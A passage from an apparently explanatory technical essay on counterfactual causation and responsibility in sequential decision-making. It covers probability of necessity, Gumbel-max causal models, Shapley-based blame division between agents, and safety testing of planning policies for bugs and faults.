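Galhotra and Halpern (2024) argue in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* that independence is often realistic, and prove that assuming it narrows the probability of necessity from a range to a single value. They consider the assumption appropriate when the model includes every factor that affects the result, and inappropriate when a hidden factor affects the result under more than one action. For example, a model of the robot that recorded only "calm" or "stormy" would leave out the depth of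 the flood water, which could easily affect both routes.

A company could send a second robot along route B on the same afternoons. This would show how often both roads flood together, which is evidence about the external causes. It would not show whether the first robot would have had a puncture on route B. To conclude that, the company would still have to assume that the first robot would have had the same luck there as the second.

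### What a structural causal model adds

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that calculates each result from its causes and a random input. Once the random input is fixed, the causes fully determine the result. The three ways of drawing numbers above are different structural causal models of the same robot. The Markov decision process from the earlier sections gives only the probability of each result after each action, so it is consistent with all three.

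To determine whether one particular failure was avoidable, an analyst first infers which random inputs, such as the numbers 1 to 9, could have led to it. The analyst then changes the action and recalculates the result with those same inputs.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a model that can do this for any number of possible results. It takes the logarithm of each result's probability, adds a separate random number drawn from a lopsided bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the result with the highest total. On a stormy day on route A, the parcel is lost if the random number for "lost" exceeds the one for "delivered" by more than 2.31, which happens 9% of the time. On route B, the gap must exceed 3.48, which happens 3% of the time. Any gap above 3.48 is also above 2.31, so a third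 of the parcels lost on route A would also have been lost on route B. The model therefore gives the same answers as shared chance.

Oberst and Sontag defend this choice with a principle they call *counterfactual stability*. Under this principle, a different action could have changed the observed result to another only if it multiplies the probability of the other result by a larger factor than the probability of the observed one. They prove that when only two results are possible, stability implies that the safer action never fails where the riskier one would have succeeded. They also state that data alone cannot distinguish their model from others that fit the same probabilities.

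Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, object that stability can allow conclusions it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of the best result from 50% to 60%, lowers the chance of a middling one from 30% to 20%, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 20%. Stability allows that a patient who had a middling result without treatment might have had a bad one with it, even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Haugh and Singal also show that models other than the Gumbel-max model satisfy stability, so accepting stability does not require accepting the Gumbel-max model.

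They prefer to calculate the highest and lowest answers that any causal model allows. Their test case is a woman who dies of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refuses to pay for scans, and they calculate the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. For a hypothetical patient whose cancer was still undetected when she died, the probability is above 85% under every causal model, and the upper and lower limits are within about 10 percentage points of each other. For another patient, doctors find the cancer and begin treatment six months before her death. Few treated patients die so quickly, so her cancer was probably aggressive, and she might have died even with earlier scans. Her lower limit is close to zero, and the range is wide. A calculation that ignored what happened to each patient would put the probability near 100% for both.

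Wide ranges are a common problem when an agent makes many decisions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that ranges calculated without added assumptions are often as wide as 0% to 100%, and that the uncertainty compounds from one step to the next. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) therefore assume stability, and also that observing a result cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case. The second assumption would exclude opposed chance. They then search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have given a better result under every remaining causal model, allowing for errors in the estimated probabilities.

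Lally and colleagues compared their method with the Gumbel-max model on several simulated tasks. In a grid game called Frozen Lake, their plans scored 34.6 on average in the worst case, and the Gumbel-max plans scored −4.8. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since they designed it to do well in the worst case. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many of the agent's actions would have had to change, so an accident investigator who relied on it could conclude that one different decision would have prevented a failure when it might have taken two or three.

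Some published figures for single cases depend on assumptions of this kind. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated patient with sepsis whose treatment fails after a clinician follows an AI system's advice. They estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the advice at one step. To get a single number, they assume a condition called noise monotonicity. They point out that a model satisfying this condition exists for any set of transition probabilities, so the condition restricts only the counterfactual answers. No record of patients' progress could therefore refute it.

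Even when the causal assumption is correct, a bad model of the environment can produce wrong answers. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, using a treatment policy learned by a computer from incomplete records. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the method, would most likely have lived under the learned policy. In fact, the learned policy was worse than the original treatment. The model had no data on blood glucose, and the learned policy stopped treating patients whose glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag recommend using such results to choose cases for expert review, which seems a sensible limit on how far to trust the results.

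The same issues arise when harm is a matter of degree, such as the cost of a repair. According to *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026), the probability of necessity then depends on a single number that describes how closely the results of the two actions are linked. Analysts can vary that number and report how the answer changes. The paper finds that assuming only that the link is positive can narrow the range considerably. For the robot, a positive link would mean that a bad day for one route is at least as bad as usual for the other. The range would then be 60% to 97%, hardly narrower than before.

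### Why most failures can be avoidable when little of the risk is excess

Route B would have saved at least 60% of the parcels lost on route A, yet only a fifth of route A's risk is excess. Both figures are correct, because route B has failures of its own. For any two policies:

failures that B would have avoided − new failures that B would have caused = A's failures − B's failures

Over 1,000 days, the figures for the robot are:

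| | Shared chance | Independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A's failures that B would have avoided | 30 | 48.4 |
| New failures that B would have caused | 20 | 38.4 |
| Difference | 10 | 10 |

The difference is 10 failures, or one percentage point, whatever we assume about chance, but the number of avoidable failures is much larger and depends on that assumption.

An investigator who examines only lost parcels misses the 20 to 38 days on which route A succeeded and route B would have failed. After finding that B would have saved most of the lost parcels, the investigator might rightly tell the company to switch, but switching would reduce failures by only 10 in 1,000 days, not 30 or 48. A second investigator could then examine the parcels lost on route B and find that route A would have saved between 50% and 96% of them, even though always taking B has no excess risk for a robot that cannot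 see the weather.

Epidemiologists have long known about this gap. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a "common fallacy" to treat the excess share of cases as the probability that an exposure caused one person's disease. *Causal models in epidemiology*, which draws on work by Greenland and Robins from 1988, explains that the excess share usually understates the proportion of cases that an exposure caused, and by an unknown amount. One reason is that an exposure may bring forward an illness that would have come later anyway. Similarly, a driving policy could cause a worn tyre to burst on Monday, leading to a crash, when the tyre would otherwise have burst on Thursday. The policy would have caused Monday's crash without adding to the number of burst tyres that month.

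The gap disappears if the baseline policy never fails where the actual policy succeeds. A car that brakes slightly earlier for pedestrians may nearly meet this condition, although it could be hit from behind more often. A car that swerves more readily would avoid some collisions and cause others. Simulations that put a different driver in control will therefore overstate that driver's benefit unless they re-run trips that ended safely as well as recorded crashes.

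## Theory: dividing responsibility among several agents

The calculations so far have involved one agent, with everyone else in its environment. But a crash often involves several parties who could each have acted differently. The share of risk attributed to the first agent then depends on whether the model treats another driver as part of the environment, whose behaviour is taken as given, or as a second agent who shares responsibility.

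Mu and Najib use the example of two driverless cars approaching a junction in snow. Each can brake or keep going, and they collide unless at least one stops. On the slippery road, braking would fail with probability 0.2 for one car and 0.6 for the other. Neither car brakes, so they crash.

Suppose an investigator judges the car with better brakes and treats the other car as part of the environment. The other car does not brake, so the lowest risk the better-braked car could have achieved is 0.2, and its excess risk is 0.8. Judging the worse-braked car in the same way gives an unavoidable risk of 0.6 and an excess risk of 0.4. The two excess risks add up to 1.2, which is more than the crash probability of 1.

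If the investigators instead treat the cars as a team, the unavoidable risk is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both cars would have to slide. The team's excess risk is 0.88. Each separate calculation was correct, but together they counted some of the risk twice.

### Counting how much else would have to change

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for outcomes with several causes. If an action is a cause of an outcome, its *degree of responsibility* is:

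degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. An action that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before a sixth could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

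These numbers are not shares of anything, since the six voters in the close election have a combined score of 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also give an example in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Both people get the same score, although many of us would hold the first more responsible. (The paper puts both scores at 1/2, but by its own formula they should be 1, since the porch would have survived without either load.)

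The measure works better for finding weak points in a machine. A component with a score of 1 can cause a failure on its own, so engineers who want a fault-tolerant system should look for high scores and add backups.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what the agent believed. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

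At the snowy junction, a car's failure to brake has a degree of responsibility of 1 if its brakes would have worked and 0 if they would not. If each car's software correctly predicts that the other car will not brake, the degrees of blame are 0.8 and 0.4, the same as the separate excess risks. If the better-braked car's software wrongly predicts that the other car will brake, its degree of blame falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, because under that prediction a crash requires the other car to slide.

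An overoptimistic prediction therefore reduces the blame for the same conduct. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case where a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero when judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but high when judged by the beliefs a competent doctor should have had. The second standard seems more suitable for driverless cars, because otherwise a developer could reduce a car's blame by giving it worse predictions.

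Responsibility is also harder to score when an agent makes a long series of decisions. If a car could have avoided a crash by changing one decision, that decision scores 1, but if it would have had to change three, each scores only 1/3. So an agent could lower its score by making more mistakes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes a family of measures that removes this incentive.

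Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause to allow for agents who react to each other. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only if it already contains the antidote, then does so. Under Halpern and Pearl's widely used definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected for problems of this kind in a simulated card game, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure.

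### Weighing the cost of the alternatives

Neither of Chockler and Halpern's measures considers what it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add this. They compare the agent's action with each alternative:

blameworthiness relative to an alternative = reduction in the probability of the outcome × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

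The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, doing so would have reduced the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, but the cost is so high that Bob's blameworthiness can be close to zero.

This offers a gentler way to handle policies that are safe but slow. The earlier sections either allowed such a policy in the comparison or excluded it. With a cost term, we can allow them all and discount the expensive ones. Suppose the delivery robot can see the weather but always takes route A, which fails 5% of the time. Let N be 100, and let a late delivery cost 40 and no delivery at all cost 90:

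| Alternative | Reduction in risk | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the route by the weather | 3 points | 0 | 3 points |
| Wait for a calm day if necessary | 4 points | 40 | 2.4 points |
| Stay at home | 5 points | 90 | 0.5 points |

The robot's blameworthiness is 3 points. If a late delivery cost only 10, waiting would give 3.6 points and would become the relevant alternative. Someone still has to set the costs and N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is "somewhat subjective". They measure cost by the agent's own preferences, so a company that cared more about speed would be less blameworthy for the same danger to pedestrians.

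Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, allow the cost to be measured from society's point of view instead, which is fairer to strangers. They are mainly concerned, though, with how the formula fails when many agents act at once. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that ten others will overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. No fisherman could have made much difference alone, so the formula gives each a blameworthiness close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame.

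Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blameworthiness of the group first. They compare what happened with what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating, and discount the difference according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group's blameworthiness is low if no two fishermen speak the same language and high if they could easily have agreed on limits. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide this total among the members. With a hundred identical fishermen, each share is still at most 1/100, but the shares add up to the group's blameworthiness.

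A fleet of driverless cars is an easier case than the lake, because one company can change every car's behaviour with a software update. If a thousand of its cars together block a street that any one of them could have used harmlessly, the company could easily have coordinated them, so it makes sense to judge the fleet as a whole.

### The Shapley value at the snowy junction

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's total using the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Mu and Najib use it to divide the team's excess risk of 0.88 between the two cars. They call the amount to be shared the attributable value.

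The calculation starts from the safest joint policy, in which both cars brake and the risk is 0.12. It then switches the cars one at a time to what they actually did, and records how much each switch adds to the risk:

| Order of switching | Added by the better-braked car | Added by the worse-braked car |
|---|---|---|
| Better-braked car first | 0.12 to 0.6, adding 0.48 | 0.6 to 1, adding 0.4 |
| Worse-braked car first | 0.2 to 1, adding 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.2, adding 0.08 |
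| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The Shapley value averages each car's contribution over all possible orders, so the better-braked car bears 0.64 and the worse-braked car 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is unavoidable and is assigned to neither car.

One reason to consider the average over imaginary orders fair is that, in this example, it gives the same numbers as equally splitting the probability that either car could have prevented the crash. With probability 0.48, only the car with better brakes could have prevented it. With probability 0.08, only the other car could have. With probability 0.32, either could have, and with probability 0.12, neither could. If we split the 0.32 equally, the better-braked car gets 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 and the other gets 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. In the separate investigations, each car received the full 0.32, which is why the results added up to 1.2.

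This method assigns no responsibility to a car that brakes. If only the better-braked car brakes, the risk of a crash is 0.2, of which the other car is responsible for 0.08. If only the worse-braked car brakes, the risk is 0.6, of which the better-braked car is responsible for 0.48.

The figures hold only if the two cars would slide independently, which is doubtful on the same icy junction. If any ice that made the car with better brakes slide would also make the other car slide, the unavoidable risk rises from 0.12 to 0.2, and the shares become 0.6 and 0.2.

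### Should better brakes mean more responsibility?

Mu and Najib defend assigning the larger share of responsibility to the better-braked car. They argue that if one car were certain to stop whenever it braked, it could have ruled out the collision entirely, so it should bear more for not trying. This is reasonable if the question is about the moment at the junction, where both cars made the same bad choice but the better-braked car's choice made more difference.

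Giving the worse-braked car a smaller share looks less reasonable if its worse brakes are somebody's fault. Suppose the car has bald tyres, and new ones would cut its chance of sliding from 0.6 to 0.2. If its owner fits new tyres and the car still does not brake, its share doubles from 0.24 to 0.48, while the other car's share falls from 0.64 to 0.48. If the owner removes the brakes altogether, the car's share is zero and the other car's is 0.8. A fine based on these shares would reward owners for neglecting their cars, at least when those cars were not going to brake anyway.

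The problem is that the model starts after the tyres have been chosen. If the choice of tyres is part of each car's policy, the car with worse braking could also have had a 0.2 chance of sliding. The unavoidable risk is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and each car bears 0.48. This division takes the owner's neglect into account. The same reasoning applies to speed, since a car with poor grip can approach a junction more slowly.

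The original result is correct, but it measures only how much each car could have helped once both had arrived with the brakes and tyres they had. Whether that is the right measure depends on why one car stops less reliably. If the cause is unforeseeable ice on its side of the junction, the original shares seem fair.

### Properties that cannot all hold at once

The Shapley value has some attractive properties. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined how it and several rivals perform when a team falls short of the best result it could have achieved. They considered four properties in particular:

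- **Efficiency:** the agents' blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- **Symmetry:** agents who contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent who makes no difference, alone or in any group, gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well, if the others' policies stay the same.

The Shapley value has the first three. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all four. Their proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2 and then receive a joint reward:

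| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents choose 0, they fall 2 short of the best reward. Either could have fixed this alone by choosing 2, so symmetry and efficiency require each to get a blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 switches to 1. The reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, so by invariance it gets no blame. By efficiency, agent 1 then gets all 1.1, so its blame has risen even though it improved the team's result.

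A company whose penalties followed the Shapley value might have a reason to withhold a modest safety improvement if that improvement also made the other party's mistakes irrelevant.

One alternative is to blame each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, as the separate investigations did at the junction. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this the marginal contribution. It always satisfies performance monotonicity, but the total can be too high or too low. They also propose a compromise called average participation. For every possible group of agents, it takes the improvement that the group could have made, divides this equally among those members who can make a difference, and then averages over the groups. For the two cars at the junction, the three methods give:

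| Method | Better-braked car | Worse-braked car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Average participation never assigns more than the shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves some of the avoidable risk unassigned.

The researchers tested the methods in two small simulations. In one, an agent steered a character across a grid while another could override its moves for a small penalty. The overriding agent did best when it had an accurate model of its partner's habits. Marginal contribution and average participation also assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value did not. In the other simulation, four agents had to arrange themselves correctly on a graph. When success required at least two of them to change,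 marginal contribution assigned no blame, as in the fishermen example, while the Shapley value still assigned the whole shortfall.

Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Efficiency seems essential for dividing the cost of an accident, because somebody has to pay all of it, while performance monotonicity matters more for encouraging safer policies.

All these methods require knowing each agent's policy. When the researchers had to estimate the policies, the simplest method typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious method assigns each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. No agent then gets too much blame, but the total is too low, which weakens the incentive to behave well.

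Triantafyllou and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to their own approach. Two drivers below the speed limit collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident, while the other would probably have avoided it by speeding. The example assumes that stopping at the sign would not have helped, though it is hard to see why. A measure based only on consequences assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. Most people would want to blame the driver who ran the sign, and a rule-based account of fault would support them. Allowing only lawful policies would remove the blame from the law-abiding driver, but it would not add any to the other.

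### Tracing one decision through later events

So far we have divided responsibility for an outcome among agents. We can also ask how a single decision affected the outcome. A different decision might have changed the outcome because other agents would have responded differently, or because the world would have developed differently.

In the simulated sepsis case from the previous section, overriding the AI system's advice at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this effect by replaying the case in two stages:

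1. Leave the decision at step 10 as it was, but make the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have acted following an override. The chance of success rises from zero to 37.4%.
2. Keep those later actions and also change the decision at step 10, so that the patient's condition responds to it. The chance rises to 82%.

The later actions therefore account for 37.4 points, or 45.6% of the effect, and the changes in the patient's condition account for 44.6 points, or 54.4%. The two parts always add up to the total, because the second stage starts where the first one ends.

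Measuring the patient's part separately, by overriding the advice and leaving all later actions as they were, could give two parts that don't add up to 82%, because a change in the patient may help only if the later treatment changes too. The order of the stages is a convention. Changing the patient's condition first would also give two parts that add up to 82%, but the split could be different.

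The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. It divides the second part among the patient's states at different times, according to how much each state would help predict the effect. Here, nearly all of the second part goes to the patient's state at step 13.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the result to refine judgements of blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, and perhaps how they will react later, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. The AI's responses account for 26.5% of the effect, so the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. This split relies on the same causal assumption as the 82%, and on the clinician having had no way to anticipate the AI.

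To test the method more widely, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the effects through the clinician and through the AI separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect. As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, the clinician's share of the later effect fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

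That is a sensible description of who was making the decisions. But as a measure of responsibility, it has the same weakness as the shares at the junction, because it takes the clinician's level of trust as given. Deciding never to check the AI's advice is also a choice, and possibly the most important one.

A second experiment shows a similar limitation. A language model acted as planner for two agents that collected and delivered coloured objects on a grid. The researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of its assigned pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. The method attributed to that agent all of the effect that passed through later actions. It attributed none to the other agent, which had not changed its behaviour, and none to the planner, which had changed its instructions but could affect the world only through the agents. An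 investigator who wanted to know whether a dispatcher or a remote operator had contributed to an accident would need a method that gives some weight to instructions.

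## Experiments that search simulations for avoidable failures

Developers can look for a policy's failures in simulation before they deploy it. A common method is to have a search program change the starting position, the weather or the traffic until the policy fails. Some of the failures it finds would have happened under any policy. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a policy that lands a simulated spaceship. The tester varies the starting height and the fuel, and checks whether the ship lands without crashing or running out of fuel. A search that is free to reduce the fuel will eventually leave too little for any policy to land the ship, and this test would still record a failure.

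Steinmetz and colleagues exclude such failures by counting a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from it. They tested neural-network policies for ten families of planning puzzles, using random walks to generate up to 200 test positions per puzzle. In seven families, the player can undo every action, so whenever the policy failed to reach the goal, another policy could have reached it. In the other three, a player can get permanently stuck, and the requirement excluded nearly all failures. In two of these families, only 1.1% and 4.6% of failures were avoidable. In the third, called Spanner, the policy failed from about 140 of the 143 test positions in an average puzzle, but none of those failures was avoidable, so a tester who counted them would have rejected a policy that solved every solvable position.

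Steinmetz and colleagues could be sure of this because they wrote a program for each of the three families to determine which positions were solvable. Testers usually have no such program and must settle for a *test oracle*, a method that confirms some bugs and misses others. Planning software already makes quick estimates of the best achievable result, which a tester might use for this purpose. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that an optimistic estimate cannot confirm a bug, because the true best result may be no better than what the policy achieved. To confirm a bug from such estimates, a tester needs an actual alternative that does better.

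### From an unsafe run to a faulty decision

A bug shows that the policy goes wrong somewhere after a given state, but not where. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, added a step that finds the decision responsible. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action without giving probabilities, and their definitions consider the worst outcome:

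- A policy is *safe* from a state if none of its possible runs from there reaches a failure.
- A state is *safe* if at least one policy is safe from it.
- A *bug* is a safe state from which the tested policy is not safe.
- A *fault* is a decision, made in a safe state, that could lead to an unsafe one.

The calculation resembles the earlier one for unavoidable risk, with the worst next state in place of the average. Let w equal 1 in a failure state. Elsewhere:

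w(s) = the minimum, over actions, of the maximum of w(s′) over the possible next states s′

Safe states have w = 0 and unsafe states have w = 1. If loops allow more than one solution, the smallest is correct. A fault is an action that could take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one.

Suppose a car turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates towards a wall. Every state since the corner is a bug, because the policy will hit the wall from there and another policy would not. The fault is the decision after which the car can no longer stop in time.

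Jain and colleagues find such decisions in three steps:

1. *Search for an unsafe run.* The policy chooses the actions and a search program chooses their outcomes, favouring those that bring the state closer to a failure. If several outcomes look equally close, the program can look further ahead.
2. *Test whether a safe policy existed.* For each state on the run, another program looks for a policy that would have avoided failure whatever happened.
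3. *Locate the fault.* Working backwards from the failure, the program looks for decisions that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

They tested this on 13 sets of benchmark tasks, including solving sliding-tile puzzles, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a truck with unreliable brakes along a line without running off the end. For most tasks, they trained several neural networks and kept the best performer that was still unsafe. The guided search found many more unsafe runs than a random search, except in the block-stacking tasks, where neither found any, and in the control tasks, where each action has only one outcome, so there is nothing to guide.

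The second step took little computation. Jain and colleagues allowed 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory for each state, but the better programs settled almost every state in a fraction of a second. The standard method, which recalculates every state's value, usually ran out of memory while it was still listing the states. The most effective program overall was TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues adapted from a 1972 algorithm for finding loops.

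TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. A run can contain several because a faulty decision makes failure possible but not certain. For example, a car might run a red light without crashing and then run another. In the remaining 14% of runs, either the starting state was already unsafe or the program ran out of time or memory, so at most 14% of these failures were unavoidable in the worst-case sense.

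### Repairs that change only a few decisions

Jain and colleagues also asked how much of the policy would have to change. They call a state an *r-bug* if the tested policy is unsafe from it, but a policy that makes at most r different decisions on any run would be safe. If r is 1, changing one decision per run is enough to guarantee safety.

No fixed number of changes can repair some bugs. If a truck can stay safe only by driving around a loop forever, and the tested policy makes a mistake on every lap, the repair must correct it on every lap. In the experiments, one change was not enough for a considerable share of the bugs. Proving that one change would be enough was usually harder than proving that some safe policy existed, because the quickest proof of safety was often a loop. The search restricted to one change was faster at showing that no such repair existed, but a failure that one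 change cannot fix may still be avoidable with more.

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues went on to repair the faults. Their policies add up the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers changed those outputs as little as possible while forcing the policy to choose a different action in each faulty state. The new action could be faulty too, so they searched again and repeated the repair. With very few exceptions across the 13 sets of tasks, this substantially reduced the share of starting states from which the policy was unsafe, and the policy reached its goal at least as often as before. This is good evidence that the faults had made the policies less safe.

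### Faster ways to decide whether a state is safe

TarjanSafe tries an action, follows each possible outcome in turn, and rejects the action as soon as one outcome proves unsafe. If it returns to a state it is still exploring, it has found a loop, and a policy that can repeat a loop forever without failing is safe. But it cannot record most states in a loop as safe until it has explored the whole loop.

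*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) showed that TarjanSafe can be extremely slow. The paper describes a task with d layers of two states each, in which every path leads back to the start. Nothing in the task is dangerous, but TarjanSafe explores the same states again by every possible route. The task has 2d + 2 states and 2ᵈ routes, so with 30 layers it has 62 states and more than a billion routes.

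Another method works backwards from the failure states. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions, but on the benchmarks it ran out of memory while listing the failure states. Schmalz and Jain therefore proposed iPI (improved policy iteration), which follows one candidate policy and switches to another action wherever it meets a state already marked unsafe. If every action in a state could lead to a marked state, iPI marks that state too. It then restarts with the marks in place, repeating this until it either completes a policy that meets no marked state or marks the starting state. Each round that doesn't complete a policy marks at least one new state, so there cannot be more rounds than states. In the worst case, the running time grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

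On Jain and colleagues' benchmarks, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast, and iPI solved almost every case within a second. Some tasks had as many as 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70, which allows far more combinations than any computer could list. Schmalz and Jain added a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between obstacles and returns to the left edge each time it reaches the right edge. When the starting state was safe, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. When it was unsafe, the two performed similarly, because a program can often prove a state unsafe without exploring every route.

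These programs need a formal model of the environment. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with earlier versions from its training, which developers already have. If any earlier version does better from some state, that state is a bug. The method can also switch between versions during a run, so even a version that never reaches the goal may be useful for part of the run. On puzzles without chance events, the method was competitive with the best existing oracles, and combining it with them worked better still. It can confirm bugs but not rule them out, because when every saved version fails, the failure may be unavoidable or the training may never have produced a good enough policy.

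### When no state is safe

Jain and colleagues' definitions all depend on avoiding failure with certainty. The delivery robot from the earlier sections can't do that, because both of its routes sometimes fail in both kinds of weather. None of its starting states is safe, so the policy of always taking route A has no bugs and no faults, even though it has 1 percentage point of excess risk, or 3 points if the comparison policies can see the weather. In the game of Orchard, the raven can always win by luck until the last fruit is picked, so a player who makes every wrong choice also commits no faults.

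The definitions can also be too strict. If a perfectly safe alternative exists, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster counts as a fault, just like an action with a 50% chance.

Cascioli and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Their method is mainly for cases where a safe policy exists, as it does in 12 of their 13 sets of tasks. Whether a safe policy exists depends partly on which outcomes the model includes. Someone who leaves out meteorites has decided, without giving a number, that the danger is small enough to ignore.

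For other cases, they suggest requiring safety wherever it is possible. They note that nobody can guarantee safe driving on an icy road, but we still do not want cars to run red lights. Their definition only partly meets this requirement. If a car is already on ice and no policy can guarantee its safety, it is not in a safe state under the definition, so running a red light there does not count as a fault.

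A probabilistic version could replace certainty with a limit B on the failure probability. A fault would then be a decision that makes it impossible to stay within B. Cascioli and colleagues mention this definition but leave finding such faults to future work.

Whether the robot's choice counts as a fault would depend on the limit, B. Without a weather report, its lowest possible failure probability is 4%, and route A gives 5%. Choosing route A is a fault if B is 4.5% but not if B is 6%. If B is 3%, no policy can meet the limit, so no decision can lose the chance of meeting it, and none is a fault. Whoever sets B therefore needs to know the unavoidable risk first.

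*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of designing a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. A shield that enforces a probabilistic limit must do more than check each action separately, because two actions may each add a tolerable risk but together exceed the limit. Whether to allow the second depends on whether the agent took the first.

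Whether an agent's choice is acceptable under a risk limit can depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the failure probability is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both rooms does not. An observer who sees the agent choose the fatal exit in the first room cannot tell which policy it has. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every policy that meets it unchanged.

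A graded measure seems more suitable for dividing up risk than a verdict of "fault" or "no fault". The difference m(s, a) − m(s), defined earlier, is the amount by which an action raises the lowest achievable failure probability. It needs no limit, and it would distinguish the one-in-a-billion danger from the 50% one. One of Heck and colleagues' shields similarly tracks the risk that the agent has taken beyond that of the safest policy, and permits only the safest actions once this exceeds a limit. In tests it blocked only a few, clearly dangerous actions, but it gives only a weak guarantee of safety. To measure faults this way, testers would need a probability for every outcome and the unavoidable risk at each state on the run. Jain and colleagues' method requires neither.

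### Replaying collisions at a junction

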